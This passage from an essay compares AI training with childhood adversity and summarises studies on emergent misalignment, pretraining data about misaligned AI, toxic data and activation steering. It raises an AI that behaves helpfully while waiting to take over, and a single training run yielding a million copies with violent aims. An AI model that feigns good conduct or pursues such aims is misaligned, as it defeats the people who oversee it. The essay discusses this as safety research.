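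The damage was also easy to undo. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. This recovery is poor evidence of robustness, though it looks remarkable beside the Bucharest trial, in which years of foster care closed about a third of the gap in IQ. If a few thousand bad examples can spoil a model's conduct and a few hundred good ones can restore it, its conduct depends heavily on its most recent training.

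In a study published in January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues looked at an earlier stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text was about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then described situations to the models and measured how often the models chose a misaligned action. Documents about misaligned AI made this noticeably more common, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless weakened these differences but did not remove them.

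Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing early upbringing, and it counts against the view that early training doesn't matter. However, choosing the right action in a described situation doesn't show that a system has good values. A critic of this approach has pointed out that a story about a helpful AI is equally consistent with an AI that is helpful because it is waiting for a chance to take over. Children's good conduct can also be explained by different motives.

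The third result seems to point the other way. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that some toxic text in early training can make a model easier to correct. They trained models with about a billion parameters on ordinary web pages mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse. Without correction, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text. The researchers then applied a correction that shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. After this, models whose training data included around 10 per cent toxic text were less toxic than models trained only on clean text and kept more of their general ability.

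Researchers make such a correction by comparing a model's internal activity on two kinds of text and pushing the activity along the difference. Turner's team used a similar method, which Pope described to AXRP. They subtracted the activity for the word "bad" from that for "good" and added a little of the result while a model was writing a plan, which made the plan somewhat nicer. The method works best if the model represents the unwanted quality separately from everything else. Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly. In a model trained on almost none, the representation of toxicity overlaps with representations of other things, so pushing against it also disturbs harmless writing.

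The toxic text helped only because somebody corrected the model afterwards. This doesn't show that bad data is harmless, just as a successful foster placement doesn't show that the institution did no damage. The models were also very small by current standards, and avoiding abusive language is only a small part of having good values.

### Where the comparison with childhood breaks down

Most childhood adversity consists of pain, fear or the absence of care, while bad training data consists of examples for a language model to imitate. A boy whose father beats him sees an example of violence, but he also knows how it feels to be hit, and he may decide never to do it to anyone. A model that learns from a description of the beating is not the victim. The good outcomes of abused children therefore provide little evidence about how a model will respond to cruel text, and the experiments with toxic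 data provide little evidence about abuse.

Even a bad childhood usually includes things an AI's training can leave out. Most neglected children have met people who were kind to them, have needed help, and have had to live with others who could hit back or walk away. Byrnes thinks developers will be under pressure to leave out real relationships in particular. If an AI learned 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but only if it did not have to wait for human parents to answer. A company that insisted on thousands of hours of conversation would fall behind one that did not. He suggests an AI could learn mostly by watching videos of people, which can run at any speed.

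Failures also have different consequences, and a success rate that would be encouraging among children could be disastrous for a single widely used AI model. In Widom's study, about 18 per cent of the maltreated group had an arrest for violence. Among 1,000 such people, that would be about 180, whom the other 820, the police and the courts could restrain. If a training method has an 18 per cent chance of producing an AI with violent aims, and a company runs a million copies of the result, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the copies is violent and an 18 per cent chance that all of them are.

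AI developers have a major advantage over resilience researchers, who cannot ethically assign children to neglect. A laboratory can train two models that are identical except for their data, as Tice and Li did, and discard the one that turns out badly. Such experiments can separate causes that always occur together in families. Developers will learn more from them than from the Kauai study about whether poor training data gives an AI bad values, provided that someone finds a way to distinguish an AI with good values from one that only behaves well.
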